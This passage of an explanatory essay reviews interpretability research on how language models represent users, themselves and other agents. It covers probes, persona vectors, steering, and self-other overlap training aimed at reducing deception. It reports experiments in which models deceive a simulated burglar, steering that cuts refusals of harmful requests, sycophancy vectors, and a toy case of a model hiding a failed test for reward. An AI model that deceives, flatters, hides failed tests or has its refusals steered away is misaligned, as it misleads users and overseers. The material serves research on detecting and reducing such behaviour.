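Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in a talk whether the probes capture attributes of users or only of their words. A probe labels someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, but it may be detecting the car's name. Garg later tested this by training a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without a language model.

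| Attribute | Chen and colleagues' best probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The classifier partly detected the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The probes' accuracy is therefore no evidence that Llama has a model of its user, though it may still have one. The steering results are better evidence because they show the directions affect the answers. But a direction for luxury vocabulary could also change travel advice without representing the user's wealth.

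In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral student at Princeton, had copies of the same Llama model hold conversations after telling them in a prompt that their partner was a human or an AI. In the control condition, "a human" or "an AI" appeared in the prompt only as a meaningless code word. The best probe for the partner's identity was 79.5% accurate, while the best probe for the code word was only 55% accurate, so the words in the prompt can't explain the result.

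However, the conversations themselves might reveal whether a partner was supposedly human. The models asked supposed humans more questions and used more filler words with them, while the code word did not change how they talked. A probe that reads the activations after several turns could be detecting this difference in style. Running Garg's kind of classifier on Metzgar's conversations would show how well the supposed humans can be identified from style.

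Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found another weakness in probes trained on obvious clues. In Llama-3.1-8B, such probes scored 0.99 on similar clues but only 0.43 on the model's beliefs about users in natural conversations. The researchers therefore used the model's own beliefs as labels, which they obtained by asking it multiple-choice questions about each user. They used one learned mapping to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, and another to add those numbers to the activations of a second copy that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained both mappings until the second copy gave the same answers as the first.

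Steering with the compressed representation changed 78% of Llama's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering. But it also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so a user who corrected one guess on a dashboard might unknowingly alter several more.

User intent was one of the attributes Holmov and colleagues studied. When they steered the model towards representing the user as benign, it refused 62% of harmful requests instead of 98%. Steering along the gender direction had much less effect. These results come close to showing that a model acts on an estimate of another agent's intent, and a search for an agent-neutral representation of intent would start from such an estimate.

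The direction may represent something other than intent, though. Many of the adversarial users in the training data were making harmful requests, so the direction could represent the harmfulness of the request or simply refusal. It also had an average cosine of 0.91 with the directions for three other attributes, including the user's trust in AI, so it is not very specific to intent. A better test would include a homeowner who asks how to stop a burglar. The model should represent the homeowner's intent as good and the burglar's as bad, even though both appear in the same message.

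### When the display is about somebody else

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study could correct the dashboard because they knew their own age and education. If Bob's assistant displayed "Alice: unreliable", Bob might have no way to check it, and Alice might never see it. An agent-neutral representation would give Carol the same reading, but that wouldn't confirm Bob's, because both come from the same model. The display should therefore link to the evidence in the text, such as Alice's three missed repayments.

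People may also trust a system more because it has a display, whether or not the display helps them. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, showed people who were designing chatbots a chart of each bot's predicted traits, such as empathy and toxicity. The chart raised their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. The study also reports that participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, but it compared their judgements with the activation-based scores, so some of the errors may have been in the scores.

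### Comparing a model with its own standard

Suppose a model represents Alice as unreliable because she hides failed tests. If the same direction in its activations also tracks the model's own conduct, a developer could check whether the model meets the standard it applies to Alice, without first defining reliability.

Models have directions for their own character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for finding them in two open models. An automated system writes prompts that make a model show a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), or its opposite. Subtracting the average activations for replies that show the opposite from the average for replies that show the trait gives a vector for the trait. Adding the sycophancy vector to the model's activations makes it flatter people, and measuring the activations along that vector before a reply helps predict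 whether the reply will be sycophantic.

The vectors also respond to replies that the model didn't write. Anthropic used them to select conversations from a large public collection, and models trained on the conversations with the strongest sycophancy readings became the most sycophantic. However, an assistant was speaking in all of these conversations, so a vector for "the assistant is flattering the user" would produce the same results. Such a vector wouldn't help compare the assistant with Alice.

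Research on the assistant as a character gives some reason to expect shared codes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The main axis of variation among these averages ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant near the consultant end. Gemma 2 27B had nearly identical axes before it was trained as an assistant, when it processed the same answers. A model may therefore build its assistant partly out of human characters it learned about from text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that trait vectors change most early in pretraining, though they keep changing throughout it.

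In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B acting as the default assistant, playing four personas and writing stories. They used a sparse autoencoder to find directions that produce typical assistant behaviour, such as offering help. On average, these directions were active in 82% of the assistant's samples and 57% of the personas', but in at most about 2% of the stories. A direction for comforting the user was active almost every time, even when the model was playing a dog. A probe trained while the model plays Alice might therefore transfer to the assistant better than one trained on stories about her.

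But the method would have missed an agent-neutral direction, because Danilov and colleagues were looking for differences and discarded directions that were active about equally often in all the settings. Those could have included a direction for honesty that applied to the assistant, the personas and the characters in stories.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* provides more direct evidence against a shared code. It found that a model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on which persona it has adopted, and that these differences affect how well probes work. Bogdan and Lindsey found self-descriptions in the same slots as descriptions of other people, but an agent can describe itself as honest without being honest.

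A developer could test whether a model judges itself by the same standard as other agents. The developer would show the model a log in which an agent kept six of ten promises, once as another agent's log and once as the model's own. If a reliability probe that transfers between agents read 0.5 for the other agent and 0.8 for the model, the model would be applying a more lenient standard to itself. If the probe read 0.5 both times, the standard would be the same, and the developer could ask whether the model's real record is any better than six in ten.

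A model's standard for reliability can be consistent and still be bad. For example, if the training text portrays confident people as reliable, a model that bluffs may fully meet its own standard.

### Why a shared code is not a motive

Even a good standard applied equally to everyone wouldn't give a model the goal of meeting it. The term "agent-neutral" can mislead here, because in moral philosophy an agent-neutral reason is a reason to act, whereas an agent-neutral representation only describes agents. For example, a con artist may be an excellent judge of honesty and use that skill to choose victims.

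Suppose a model can report a failed test or hide it, and it chooses the option with the higher score:

score = w × reliability + reward

Reporting has a reliability of +1 and a reward of 0, while hiding has a reliability of −1 and a reward of 3. If w is 1, reporting scores 1 and hiding scores 2, so the model hides the test. If w is 2, reporting scores 2 and hiding scores 1, so it reports the test. The model represents reliability the same way in both cases. Its motive to be reliable depends on w, which a probe for reliability doesn't measure.

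Steering shows that a trait's direction can affect behaviour, but not whether the model prefers more or less of the trait. Researchers can make a model more sycophantic by adding a sycophancy vector and less sycophantic by subtracting it. A developer who wanted a reliable model would still have to train it to choose reliable actions.

### Training a model to represent itself and others alike

One proposal is to change the representation directly. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy, which suggests that unusually altruistic people's brains respond more similarly to their own distress and to other people's. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one pair, either the model or a burglar called Bob has the goal of stealing an item, and the model has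 to suggest a room to itself or to Bob. They then trained the model to make its activations for the two prompts more alike, using this loss:

loss = mean of (self activation − other activation)²

The calculation used one layer's attention output. To test for deception, the researchers told the model that it and Bob both wanted to steal an expensive item, and that Bob was asking where the item was. They counted it as deception if the model pointed Bob to the room with a cheap item.

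| Model | Deceptive before | After a request to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general ability test hardly changed for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the other two. In the larger models, the effect carried over well to new scenarios, but Mistral still deceived Bob almost every time in a treasure hunt and 59% of the time in an escape room.

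These effects are large, but they may not show that the models became more honest. In the main test, the honest answer is always the room with the expensive item. The natural answer to the training prompts about the model itself is also the room with the item it wants. So the training may have taught the models to name the room with the most desirable item, regardless of who is asking or why. Adding cases in which Bob asks for the cheap item would test this. Carauleanu and colleagues note that their scenarios are simple and that they haven't tested models that conceal their intent over long periods.

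It is also unclear how much the representations of self and other came to overlap. In Mistral, the average squared difference between them across the feed-forward layers fell from 0.107 to 0.078, or 27%. Shrinking every activation by 15% would produce about the same fall without making the two representations any more alike. In Gemma, the difference in those layers didn't change, although it fell by 30% in the attention layers. Dividing the difference by the overall size of the activations would give a fairer measure.

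In a second experiment, a simulated blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a simulated red agent followed it. The researchers compared the blue agent's activations when the red agent was in view with its activations when the red agent was out of sight. The two sets of activations overlapped less in blue agents trained to lure the red agent into a trap than in honest ones. But the honest blue agents had no reason to react to the red agent, since they earned their reward by going straight to the goal. High overlap could therefore be a sign of indifference to others rather than honesty.

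### Why overlap is different from neutrality

Overlap training makes a model's codes for itself and for others alike, but a model with an agent-neutral code for a trait must still distinguish the agents. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt is about the model and −1 if it is about Bob, and the second measures how strongly that agent wants to steal. If both want to steal equally, the activations might be (1, 0.5) for the model and (−1, 0.5) for Bob. The code for the desire is already agent-neutral, because the second number means the same thing for both agents.

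The loss is nevertheless (2² + 0²)/2 = 2, all from the number that distinguishes the agents. Training could reduce it to zero by moving both activations to (0, 0.5). The network would then represent that somebody wants to steal, but not who. Training could also reach zero loss by moving both to (0, 0), which contains no information about the desire.

The models kept much of the distinction between self and other after training. Carauleanu and colleagues tested them on a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma still answered perfectly, and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time. In the experiment with simulated agents, the loss included a term that penalised changes in the agent's movements, partly to keep training from pushing overlap too far.

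Training for neutrality would need different pairs, in which Bob and Carol each give an account of Alice based on the same facts. The training would penalise any difference between the model's readings of Alice in the two accounts. A network could satisfy this by giving everyone the same reading, so the training would also have to penalise wrong readings of characters whose records are known.

Training against a probe can make the probe less informative, because the network may learn to encode the property differently without changing its behaviour.

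Anthropic's preventative steering uses trait vectors in training without penalising the model's readings along them. It adds the vector for a bad trait while the model learns from data that would otherwise teach it that trait. Suppose the model's sycophancy is 1 and ordinary training on the data would raise it to 5. If the developer adds 4 during training, the model already fits the data, and its sycophancy returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector. In Anthropic's experiments, this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on a standard test of knowledge, while subtracting the vectors after training made the models less capable. A developer with a vector for unreliability could try the same method, but the vector would have to represent the model's own unreliable conduct. A vector that represented only the model's opinion of other agents might leave that conduct unchanged.
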